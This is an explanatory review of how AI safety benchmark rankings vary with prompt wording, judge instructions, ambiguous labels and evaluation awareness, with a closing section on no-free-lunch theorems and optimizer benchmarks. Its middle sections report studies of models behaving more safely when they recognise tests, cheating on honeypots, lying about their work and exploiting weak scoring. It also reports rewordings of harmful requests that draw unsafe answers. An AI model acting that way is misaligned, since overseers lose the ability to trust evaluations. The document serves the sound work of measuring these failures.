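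Gringras also reports that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the scaffold only 0.5%, a ratio of about 33. That ratio is large mainly because BBQ is much easier than the sycophancy test, which has little bearing on how the models rank. Rankings depend on whether models respond differently to a change of benchmark, which explains 1.9% of the variation, or to a change of scaffold, which explains 0.5%. By this measure, benchmarks still matter more than scaffolds, but only by a factor of about four.

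### One wording or any of five

Safety tests usually put each harmful request to a model in only one wording. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how much such tests miss. They took 370 harmful requests from existing benchmarks and prepared five forms of each: the standard English wording, a paraphrase, a translation, a mixture of two languages and an indirect question. Five models received the same texts, and Claude judged whether each response gave useful help with the request.

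The models' mean rate of unsafe responses was fairly stable, ranging from 8% to 13% across the five forms. Zhou and colleagues compared each model's result on the standard wording with its result on each of the other four forms. The difference was significant in only six of these 20 comparisons, and in five of those six the model was safer on the new form.

But different seeds failed in different forms. To capture this, Zhou and colleagues counted a seed as a failure if any of its forms drew an unsafe response. With u(s, f) equal to 1 if the response to seed s in form f is unsafe and 0 otherwise, the union of failures over N seeds is

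U = (1/N) Σₛ max_f u(s, f)

The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses. The second column of figures is the average of the five rates that Zhou and colleagues report for each model.

| Model | Standard wording | Average of five forms | Worst single form | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 | 8.8 | 13.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 10.2 | 14.9 | 27.8 |
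| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.9 | 15.1 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 25.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe responses to 55 seeds in the standard wording, and to another 48 only in some other form. A test with the standard wording alone would have recorded those 48, or 13% of all seeds, as safe. For the other models, the share was between 5.4% and 9.2%.

The study reports scores without ranking the models, but its figures show that the order can depend on the measure. The average over the five forms gives the same order as the standard wording, while the union moves Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to last. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 could easily be chance. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was level with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the standard wording, and on the union it is 7.3 points worse, a little over two standard errors.

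The union is the relevant measure for a determined user, but it shouldn't be compared directly with a failure rate for one attempt, because it counts a failure on any of several attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) warn in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often compare rates that measure different things, which is like comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Like Thomas and Thomas's inconsistency rate, a union also depends on the number of forms, so two models' unions are comparable only if both models faced the same forms.

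*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes a similar measure for capability tests. It recommends reporting strict accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly in every paraphrase, alongside average accuracy and the share it answers correctly in at least one paraphrase. For safety tests, the equivalent strict safe rate is the share of prompts a model handles safely in every version, and the union of failures is 100% minus that rate.

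### Is the extra exposure real?

The union's failure rate can never be lower than that of the worst single form, so it isn't surprising that it was higher for all five models. Zhou and colleagues report 95% intervals for the difference that exclude zero, but this happens fairly easily when a difference can't be negative. A more useful comparison would be with repeating the same wording five times, which might have produced just as many new failures.

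Zhou and colleagues checked whether random variation between runs could explain the new failures by sending the standard wording five times to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 at temperature zero. Nearly all of DeepSeek-V3's repeated responses differed in wording, but the judge's verdict didn't change for any of the 370 seeds on either model. Changing the form exposed new failures on 9.2% and 6.2% of the seeds for these two models, so random variation is an unlikely explanation. They didn't repeat the check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had by far the largest gap. Real products also often use higher temperatures, at which repetition alone might expose some failures.

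Mistakes by the judge could also inflate the union, because it counts every false alarm in any of the five forms. A person who marked 185 responses agreed closely with Claude's verdicts, though slightly less on responses to the non-English forms. A second judge, GPT-4o, gave the same verdict as Claude on 95% of another 250 responses, but most of those were clearly safe. The published counts imply that the two judges agreed on only 14 of the 26 responses that at least one of them called unsafe. The size of the union could therefore change noticeably with another judge, even if the effect itself is real.

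Some rewordings may also have changed the request. Claude judged that the indirect question kept the original intent in 82% of cases, compared with 92–94% for the other new forms. When Zhou and colleagues removed the doubtful rewordings, Gemini 2.5 Pro's union fell only from 27.8% to 25.9%, so changed requests explain little of the gap. The choice of forms is a bigger limitation, because three of the four new forms came from machine translation and nobody knows how well the five represent the ways people write. On average, one form revealed 53% of the failures in the union and three revealed 85%, but these figures would change with a different set of forms.

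Harmless requests show the same instability. When Zhou and colleagues put 250 harmless prompts through the same process, 6–18% got an answer in the standard wording but a refusal in some other form. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, this was more common than new failures on harmful requests. The harmful and harmless sets cover different topics, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, the results fit the simpler explanation that a change of wording can push these models either way when a request is near the boundary between answering and refusing. Making a model refuse more often would reduce harmful answers but probably increase refusals of harmless requests.

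### Rewording the judge's instructions

A safety score can also change when the models' responses stay the same. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) collected six models' responses to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every response under 12 versions of its instructions. The instructions asked for either a claim-by-claim assessment or one overall verdict, and either did or didn't give the judge the role of an expert. Each of these four combinations came in three wordings, all with the same definition of harm.

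Across the 12 versions, the share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of this range came from wording rather than from the deliberate changes to method and role. Within one combination of method and role, the rate still varied by 20 points. If a company rejected any model with a harmful rate above 20%, DeepSeek V3 would pass under three versions and fail under nine.

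Zhang also ranked the models, and their order changed much less than their scores. The average tau between two versions was 0.89, so on average fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models switched order. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under every version, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for the lowest. A strict wording raised most models' rates, especially those that were already high.

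The judge's wording rarely affected the order of the models, except for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were too close to rank with confidence. Sonnet had the higher harmful rate under only two of the 12 versions of the wording, by 1.8 and 0.2 points. Zhang reports that the order of these two models reversed in 83.6% of resamples of the data, but this makes the order seem less stable than it was, because Zhang counted a resample if even two versions gave different orders.

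The pooled harmful rate varied by 39.6 points between versions on requests involving copyrighted text, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, so it accounts for roughly ten of the 12 points of variation in the pooled overall rate. People may reasonably disagree about whether paraphrasing a protected text is harmful, and the instructions don't settle it. Zhang didn't ask people to mark the disputed responses, so nobody knows which version is most accurate. A benchmark could reduce the problem by defining harm more precisely for copyright or by reporting that category separately.

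### Changing the judge

Zhang's average tau fell to 0.74, or about two switched pairs in 15, when the judge models varied as well as the wordings. Different judges were given different wordings, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a study of Bengali prompts, replacing the judge hardly changed the ranking. The second judge rated 50.0% of responses unsafe, compared with 53.6% for the first, and the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98.

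LLM judges seem to agree more when the harm is obvious. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges assess the safety of responses. The judges broadly agreed on subjects such as violence, but differed on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of that advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it, while the other judges were more lenient.

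The judges also sometimes changed their verdict when the same response appeared in another language or style, which a high percentage of agreement can hide. On regulated advice, one judge's safety verdicts matched across six languages about 99% of the time, but it gave nearly every response the same label, so its verdicts would have matched almost as often by chance. Corrected for chance, its agreement was only 0.09, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. All the responses came from GPT-4o mini, so these results concern the reliability of scores and can't show whether a ranking of models would change.

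A crude judge can distort results more than an inconsistent one. Gringras compared a judge with a program that looked for typical refusal phrases. Scoring with the program would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. The program found leaked information in 39% of one set of intermediate responses, while the judge found it in 4%.

### Responses that are neither safe nor harmful

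Some benchmarks let the judge give half a point to a response that is neither clearly harmful nor clearly safe. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) tested 26 open models with up to four billion parameters and found that this middle label can determine how small models rank. Many responses were incoherent or off topic, so they gave no harmful help but weren't refusals either.

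The evaluator then has to decide whether ambiguous responses count as safe, and that choice can change which model ranks as safer. On HarmBench, OPT-125M, a very small model from 2022, gave 1% harmful, 82% ambiguous and 17% safe responses. Qwen 2.5-1.5B, which is newer and more capable, gave 13% harmful, 10% ambiguous and 77% safe responses.

| Treatment of ambiguous responses | OPT-125M | Qwen 2.5-1.5B |
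|---|---|---|
| Count as harmful | 17% | 77% |
| Count as half safe | 58% | 82% |
| Leave out | about 94% | about 86% |
| Count as safe | 99% | 87% |

The models' responses and the judge's labels are the same in every row, but the ranking reverses. Unlike the swaps in Zhang's study, this reversal can involve models that are far apart.

Shaik and colleagues compared the best and worst ranks that each of 16 models received under the different treatments. On HarmBench, where 55% of the responses were ambiguous, the average gap was 7.4 places. On Simple Safety Tests, a set of short and plainly unsafe requests, only 6% were ambiguous and the average gap was less than one place. With a different judge, the average gaps were 4.5 places on HarmBench and 1.2 on Simple Safety Tests.

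Ambiguous labels were more common when a response was less fluent or less relevant to the request, so a safety score that gives credit for them partly rewards incompetence. Larger models receive far fewer of these labels, at least on AirBench, another benchmark in the study, so the problem probably affects rankings of leading models much less. For small models, counting incoherent responses as safe is reasonable if the question is whether the current model would help somebody do harm. It is a poor choice if a developer plans to train the model further, because a more capable version might understand the same requests and comply.

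## Do models behave the same when they can tell they are being tested?

A model is still being tested when researchers reword a harmful request, move it into a scaffold or change the judge. If the model recognises this and behaves more carefully as a result, every version of the test may give the same reassuring score even though the model behaves worse in ordinary use. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness", and often use the term for any resulting change in behaviour too.

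Signs of testing are one more transformation. The request, the tools and the right response stay fixed, and only the cues that this is a test change. Suppose a model recognises a share q of the prompts as tests. If it responds safely to a share s₁ of those and a share s₀ of the rest, its safety score is

S = q·s₁ + (1 − q)·s₀

The invented numbers below assume that models recognise 99% of test prompts but mistake only 5% of real requests for tests.

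| Model | Safe when it recognises a test (s₁) | Safe otherwise (s₀) | Score on the test | Score in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 80% | 97.8% | 80.9% |
| B | 95% | 92% | 95.0% | 92.2% |

Model A ranks first on the test but is clearly less safe in use. If both models still recognised 99% of the reworded versions as tests, their scores and ranking would stay the same, so rewording wouldn't reveal that the ranking is wrong.

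### How often models recognise tests

The shares in this example are realistic. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues collected GPT-5.2's responses to several benchmarks and to real ChatGPT conversations. They then showed each transcript to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether the transcript came from a test. Separate monitors searched the original reasoning for signs that the model had considered this question unprompted.

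| Source | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning considers grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

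The first column probably overstates the problem, because the question prompts the model to look for signs of a test. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every AIME problem as a test item but hardly ever reasoned about grading while solving one. The other two columns may understate the problem, since a model's written reasoning can leave out things that affect its answer. The detector relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

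Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the models did not always put into words. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's system card, quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports that, among 15 open models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, the internal signal separating tests from real use grew steadily with model size. An unchanged test can therefore become less informative as newer models recognise scenarios that earlier models took for real.

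### Sorting runs by what the model writes

Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. The simplest way to check is to group a model's test runs by what it writes about the test in its reasoning, then compare its behaviour across the groups.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behave as agents in tests and in real use. One of the tests checks whether an agent respects warnings it meets during a task. The results were compared with similar situations in de-identified logs from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, and in 4.6–23.5% of real ones. Infobae also reports that all six models did worse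 in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although the usual concern is that models behave better when tested.

The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain these results. The success rate was 46.1% overall, 61.3% in runs where the model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% in runs where it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted one may ignore it while trying to be safe.

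This comparison alone can't show that the wrong guess caused the failure. Some warnings may have been badly written, which would make them look planted and easier to dismiss. The model would then fail more often in those runs whatever it believed about the test. The comparison with real use has a similar weakness, because Hsu and Arnesen could only roughly match test scenarios to real situations, and the real ones may have been easier.

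The gaps vary enough between models that they could change the ranking. A model with a gap of 37.4 points would overtake one with a gap of 10.2 points in real use even if it had scored up to 27 points lower on the test. Still, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) reports that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. The ranking therefore stayed partly the same, though six models are too few to show how reliably this happens.

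Sorting runs this way also depends on models writing down what they have noticed, and many don't. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open models it examined almost never wrote that they were being tested. In *Eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, which covers about 32,000 runs of six models, the framing of the prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than anything the models wrote about being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and that this reasoning is harder to monitor. If that trend continues, a run that doesn't mention testing will be weaker evidence that the model didn't notice.

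### Changing only the cue

An experimenter can avoid much of the confounding by running the same scenario twice and changing only the cue that it is a test. Hsu and Arnesen also did this, and found that telling the agent it was in an evaluation produced no significant change. Naming the right objective raised success substantially, and naming the wrong one lowered it.

This experiment is better evidence than the sorted runs because the scenarios were otherwise the same. But stating the right objective in the prompt also instructs the agent what to do, just as telling it to respect warnings would. So the experiment shows that a stated objective affects behaviour, but not how much of the gap between tests and real use comes from objectives that models infer for themselves.

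Some models can behave very differently when they are told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from a honeypot, a task with a deliberately tempting opportunity to cheat. Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Claude Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 cheated less with or without the line, so the ranking stayed the same, but the gap between the models doubled from 23 to 46 percentage points. Anyone who tested only with the line would greatly overestimate the improvement between versions.

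The result comes from a couple of days' work on one honeypot, and peralice calls it very tentative. On a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%, yet the two seemed about equally prone to lying about their work and exploiting weak scoring programs. If that impression is right, Fable 5.2's lead partly reflects how well it recognises honeypots, and could shrink on tasks that don't look like honeypots.

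The wording of the cue also matters, because "this is a test" can suggest several things at once: that somebody will read the answer, that the people in the scenario are fictional, or that the model should show caution. A cue about monitoring alone can have a large effect. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment by Ray, Srivastava and colleagues in which ten models chose between following a rule and acting on a value such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when told their answers might be monitored than when told they would not be. Averaged over 32 values, the gap ranged from about 5 to 50 points, depending on the model.

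*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) separates these meanings with five cues that share an opening sentence and differ only in an added note. One note mentions that the company logs responses to improve its product, without suggesting a test. Another announces a scored safety evaluation. If refusals rise only with the second note, monitoring can't be the reason. The study gives four models every cue in six languages, so it can also show whether the effect is limited to English.

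Even the opposite of a test cue is hard to define. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to produce a particular marker when a prompt looks like a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero, but telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a company can also test a deployed model. An experimenter who told the model only that it was in deployment might therefore wrongly conclude that the behaviour didn't depend on test cues.

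### Changing the internal signal

Added cues show how a model reacts to explicit labels, but most tests don't have one. Researchers would rather make the model treat an ordinary test as real use to see what changes, and one way to do this is to edit its written reasoning. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming, discusses a 2025 study with OpenAI in which covert behaviour became more common after the researchers removed reasoning about being tested. Hobbhahn also notes that removing this written reasoning may not remove all of the model's awareness of the test.

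Steering works on the model's activations instead, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing a text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, began with 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. With a(x) for the activations at the end of prompt x, the average difference gives a direction

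v = (1/16) Σᵢ [a(real userᵢ) − a(evaluatorᵢ)]

The researchers steered the model by adding a multiple of the vector v to its activations while it wrote. Negative multiples push the activations towards "evaluator" and positive ones towards "real user".

They first checked whether the direction v could separate real conversations from questions in a test of honesty. Given one random prompt of each kind, v ranked the two correctly more than 70% of the time in all six open models, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure is for each model's best layer. Real chats also differ from test questions in subject and style, so v may partly reflect those differences.

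The internal signal was only weakly related to the evaluation awareness that models stated in their responses, with a rank correlation never above 0.19. This is partly because stated awareness was rare. In each model, at least 93.9% of 3,000 responses contained no sign of it. If only 5% of responses show any awareness, even a signal that picked out exactly those responses would have a rank correlation of only about 0.38. But in four of the six models, a random direction did at least as well as v, so the link is weak even allowing for that.

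Steering towards "evaluator" made models mention testing more. In the four models that Heidari and colleagues steered, the largest increases ranged from about 0.2 to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. These results don't show whether steering also made the models behave more safely.

Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a piece of code handles) more often in tests than in deployment. They then used steering to make it behave in tests as it did in deployment. Because they had trained the difference into the model themselves, they knew what behaviour successful steering should produce. But type hints are harmless, and a difference that arises during ordinary training may be harder to remove.

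The evidence for one leading model is mixed. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of an Anthropic system card from April 2026, suppressing signals related to testing and monitoring made the model cooperate more with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. The model may have been refusing some harmful requests partly because it recognised a test, in which case its normal score was too favourable. Or suppressing the signals may have made it less cautious in general.

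*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation. Steering gpt-oss-20b with features related to sycophancy raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming. A direction that researchers have labelled "being tested" may therefore also represent a tendency to please, or something else that affects safety scores. A steering experiment would support the first explanation only if it showed that steering doesn't change the model's answers to ordinary harmful requests in real use.

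### Do generated variants look more like tests?

Invariance tests need many versions of each item, and language models usually write them. If those versions look more artificial than the originals, models could recognise them as tests more often, and a change in score might come from that recognition instead of the new wording. No published study seems to compare how often models recognise the originals and the variants as tests.

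The effect could change a ranking. If the two invented models above recognise half of a benchmark's original items, A scores 89.0% and B scores 93.5%. If they recognise 90% of the generated variants, A rises to 96.2% and B only to 94.7%, so A takes the lead although neither model has become better at the task.

Transforming conventional benchmarks could hardly raise the rate at which GPT-5.2 identifies them as tests when asked, because it already identified 98.9–100% of the transcripts from every benchmark that Williams and colleagues tested. The variants could still make grading come up more often in its reasoning while it works. The risk that a variant makes a test more recognisable is greater for tests that start out looking like real use, such as those based on users' own messages.

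Having a model reword a test can also make the test harder to recognise. *Rephrasing Reduces Eval Awareness* describes a preliminary experiment in which Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote 290 competition mathematics problems as messages from a student asking for homework help, adding typos and slang but keeping the mathematics the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether each text came from an evaluation, using a method from Needham and colleagues (2025). It classified the rewritten problems as evaluations far less often than the originals, and only slightly more often than real conversations.

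That experiment tested for recognition in only one model. Its check that the rewritten problems were equally hard is incomplete because it covered only the 30 AIME problems, and the rewritten versions mistakenly kept the standard exam instructions. Even so, the direction of the effect seems to depend on the style of the variants. Messages in a student's voice can look more natural than the original, while an AIME problem with every word spelled backwards almost certainly looks less natural.

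Changing the style of a safety scenario may not be enough to stop models from recognizing it as a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* attributes recognition more to how plausible the task is than to how realistic the surrounding scenario is. If so, a more natural paraphrase of an implausible task would still look like a test. Researchers could find out by measuring how often models recognize each version as a test, alongside their scores. *Propensity Inference* (2026) already does something similar for test environments, estimating how changes such as adding a conflict between goals affect the odds that Claude 4.5 models mention being tested.

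### Tests drawn from real usage

Evaluators can avoid many of these cues by using messages that users really wrote, rather than imitations like RealSWE's rewritten coding requests. Williams and colleagues take conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next response. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the resulting transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real transcripts.

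Across several releases, there were 13 cases in which the frequency of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half. The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, while a conventional test built from difficult prompts was right in seven. Williams and colleagues also forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, fixing their forecasts before they looked at data from its release. Overall, these forecasts were no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The worst error was for using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search, which occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses rather than the predicted 1.7.

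Privacy limits who can run such tests. Only the developer has the recent conversations, and Williams and colleagues used only those from users who had allowed it, excluding business accounts and file attachments. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. They ranked five OpenAI models on each type of misbehaviour, once by WildChat results and once by real use. The average Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, so the public data preserved part of the order. Its forecasts were much worse for failures involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in old chats.

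WildChat also gives some evidence about whether artificial tests reorder models. Sheahan and Carroll compared its overall ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented conversations. The two rankings ordered 53 of the 55 pairs among 11 models the same way (a tau of about 0.93). They should have disagreed more if models had reacted very differently from one another to signs of testing. However, the models came out over a long period in which alignment scores generally improved, so the gaps between them may be too wide for such reactions to reverse. Sheahan and Carroll also suspect that both rankings may reflect common faults, such as made-up facts, more than the rare and serious failures that Petri targets.

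Rare failures are a problem for any test based on ordinary use. If a failure occurs with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. An evaluator would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it. So testing how a model handles a specific emergency usually requires a made-up scenario.

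As with benchmarks built from real coding sessions, evaluators who use real conversations can't isolate the effect of one feature without editing the text, which may make it look artificial again. With agents, evaluators also have to simulate the responses of the model's tools, because they can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in those simulated responses can reveal the test.

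Williams and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool calls. They used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They showed GPT-5.4 pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these materials and 49.5% when it had them. Random guessing would give 50%. However, the simulator also ran on GPT-5.4, and the researchers had tuned it using GPT-5.4 as the judge, so a different or newer model might still notice the difference.

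## Can one suite be both invariant and realistic?

One suite can contain both real conversations, to show how a model behaves in use, and edited test items, to show which features of a request change its behaviour. But no single ranking can stay the same under every change and also pick the best model for every user, so the suite's designer has to decide which changes should count and how much.

### Why no ranking survives every change

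Suppose one of three boxes holds a prize, and a searcher opens boxes until they find the prize. A searcher who always starts with box 1 opens only one box if the prize is there. To stop the labels from affecting the result, a designer could include every relabeling in the suite, so that the prize is in each box once. The table shows how many boxes each of three searchers opens.

| Search order | Prize in box 1 | Prize in box 2 | Prize in box 3 | Average |
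|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The searchers tie, and any other order would also average two looks. For N boxes with n prizes, Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the average number of looks needed to find a prize as

(N + 1)/(n + 1)

which is 4/2 = 2 here.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a general version. Averaged over all possible problems, any two search methods perform equally well, if repeat visits to the same place don't count. For example, when the goal is to find the highest point, a method that moves uphill does no better over all possible landscapes than one that moves downhill. In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that the same tie occurs within a smaller set of equally likely problems if and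 only if the set contains every relabeling of each of its problems.

No ranking with a clear winner can hold under every relabeling, because the winner would then also have the better average, and the averages are equal. A searcher that beats another under some labels must therefore lose to it under others.

The theorem doesn't rule out a ranking of language models that stays the same under meaning-preserving changes, because it is about search methods, and moving the prize changes the correct answer. The counterpart for a yes/no test would be to score it against every possible answer key. A model that answers a given question the same way every time would then average 50%, however much it knew. A useful benchmark can therefore be invariant only to some changes, and someone has to choose which ones.

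Realistic problems break the tie because some are more likely than others. If the prize is in box 1 half the time and in boxes 2 and 3 a quarter of the time each, searching in the order 1, 2, 3 takes 1.75 looks on average, while searching in the order 3, 2, 1 takes 2.25. Igel and Toussaint proved that the tie holds only if all relabelings of a problem have the same probability.

Their earlier paper, *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, shows how rarely a set of problems contains every relabeling of its members. If each of three boxes may or may not hold a prize, their formula gives 15 such sets out of 255. With eight boxes, the share is about 4 in 10^75. Real sets of problems aren't chosen at random, so their argument about structure is more convincing than this count. In most practical problems, similar solutions have similar values. For example, making a beam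 a millimetre thicker barely changes its weight. A relabeling that scatters similar solutions at random destroys this pattern, so a realistic test has to leave out most relabelings.

### How optimization benchmarks choose

People who test optimizers have made this choice openly for years. An optimizer is a program that looks for the lowest value of a function by trying different inputs, often without access to the formula. In *COCO*, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) describe a widely used platform for comparing optimizers. It presents each function in several versions, for instance with the lowest point moved to a random place. Hansen and colleagues don't regard that location as a defining feature of the function, so they average results across the different locations, and an optimizer can't win just because it tends to look near zero.

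Rotation is a harder choice. A function is separable if an optimizer can find the best value of each variable without considering the others. For example, x² + 100y² is separable. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives

50.5x² + 50.5y² − 99xy

The surface has the same shape, but the best x now depends on y.

COCO's main suite, BBOB, has 24 functions, some of which appear both with and without rotation. *Visualizations of problem landscapes*, from numbbo, the project behind COCO, lists the functions and the question each is meant to answer. The formulas of the simplest pair, functions 2 and 10, differ only by a rotation, so comparing an optimizer's results on the two shows whether it exploits separability.

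Rotating the test functions can reverse a ranking. In *Impacts of invariance in search*, Hansen, Ros and colleagues compared two optimizers, PSO and CMA-ES, on functions that are much more sensitive in some directions than in others. PSO outperformed CMA-ES by a factor of up to five on the separable versions. After rotation, CMA-ES did exactly as well as before, but PSO did much worse. *Experimental Comparisons of Derivative Free Optimization Algorithms* (2010) attributes this drop to PSO usually doing all its calculations one coordinate at a time.

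*PSO Facing Non-Separable and Ill-Conditioned Problems* argues that optimizers should be invariant to rotation because a result on one function then holds for every rotated version of it, which makes test results more predictive. But people with separable problems would give up PSO's advantage if they followed a ranking based only on rotated functions.

It is unclear whether most real problems are separable. Hansen and colleagues, describing COCO, leave open which regularities are common in practice. In *Real-Parameter Black-Box Optimization Benchmarking 2010*, Finck, Hansen and colleagues (2009) hope that BBOB reflects the harder problems users will meet. Only the first five of BBOB's 24 functions are separable, so an equal average gives non-separable functions 79% of the weight. Readers can see the effect of rotation by comparing the paired rotated and unrotated functions, but the average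 still depends on the designers' guess about real problems.

A benchmark's transformations may also affect which methods succeed over time. In a series of optimization contests, methods that depend on the coordinate axes, including PSO, declined markedly after 2014. *A Longitudinal Analysis of the CEC Single-Objective Competitions (2010-2024)* (2026) links this to the organisers' heavier use of rotation. It also shows that rotation favours a rival family, differential evolution, because adding the differences between existing candidates to create new ones works the same way in any orientation. The timing alone doesn't prove that rotation caused the decline, since the rival methods may also have improved.

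### Three ways to combine the same scores

A designer who has chosen the conditions still has to combine the results. Let sᵢ(c) be model i's score under condition c, K the number of conditions, and w(c) the share of real requests that arrive under condition c. Three common summaries are

equal average = (1/K) Σ sᵢ(c)

deployment average = Σ w(c) sᵢ(c)

worst case = the lowest sᵢ(c)

The second uses the deployment distribution, the mix of requests a model receives in real use. In this invented example, 88% of real requests are terse.

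| | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal requests | 90 | 78 | A |
| Terse requests | 60 | 66 | B |
| Equal average | 75 | 72 | A |
| Deployment average | 63.6 | 67.4 | B |
| Worst case | 60 | 66 | B |

Rearranging the test items wouldn't change any of the summaries, but which model comes out better depends on the summary used. A's developer could honestly advertise the equal average, and B's developer the worst case. A benchmark's developers should therefore choose its main summary before anyone sees the scores, and publish the score for each condition so that users can apply their own weights.

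The equal average is itself a deployment average, for a user who sends equal numbers of formal and terse requests. If p is the share of terse requests, A scores 90 − 30p and B scores 78 − 12p, so B leads when p is above two-thirds. Reporting that threshold is often more useful than reporting one average, because many users know roughly whether most of their requests are terse, but not the exact percentage.

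Some conditions shouldn't go into an average. COCO averages over problems only when a user couldn't tell them apart in advance and choose an optimizer accordingly. It reports results separately for each number of variables because users know how many their problem has. The same rule works for language models. A company that serves only German speakers should look at the German results, while one that can't predict how its customers will phrase their questions needs an average over phrasings.

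Ranking models by their worst-case score requires no weights, so it is attractive when nobody knows the deployment distribution or when failures do serious harm. But a rare condition can then determine the whole ranking. Noise also biases the worst-case score downward. Suppose a model's true score is 60 under each of ten conditions, and each measurement has an independent standard error of three points. The lowest of the ten results will average about 55. Adding conditions lowers it further, so a fair comparison requires testing every model under the same conditions with similar numbers of items. In the example with terse requests, Nash averaging, the game-based rule that ignores copied tasks, would give the same result as the worst case because it would put all the weight on those requests.

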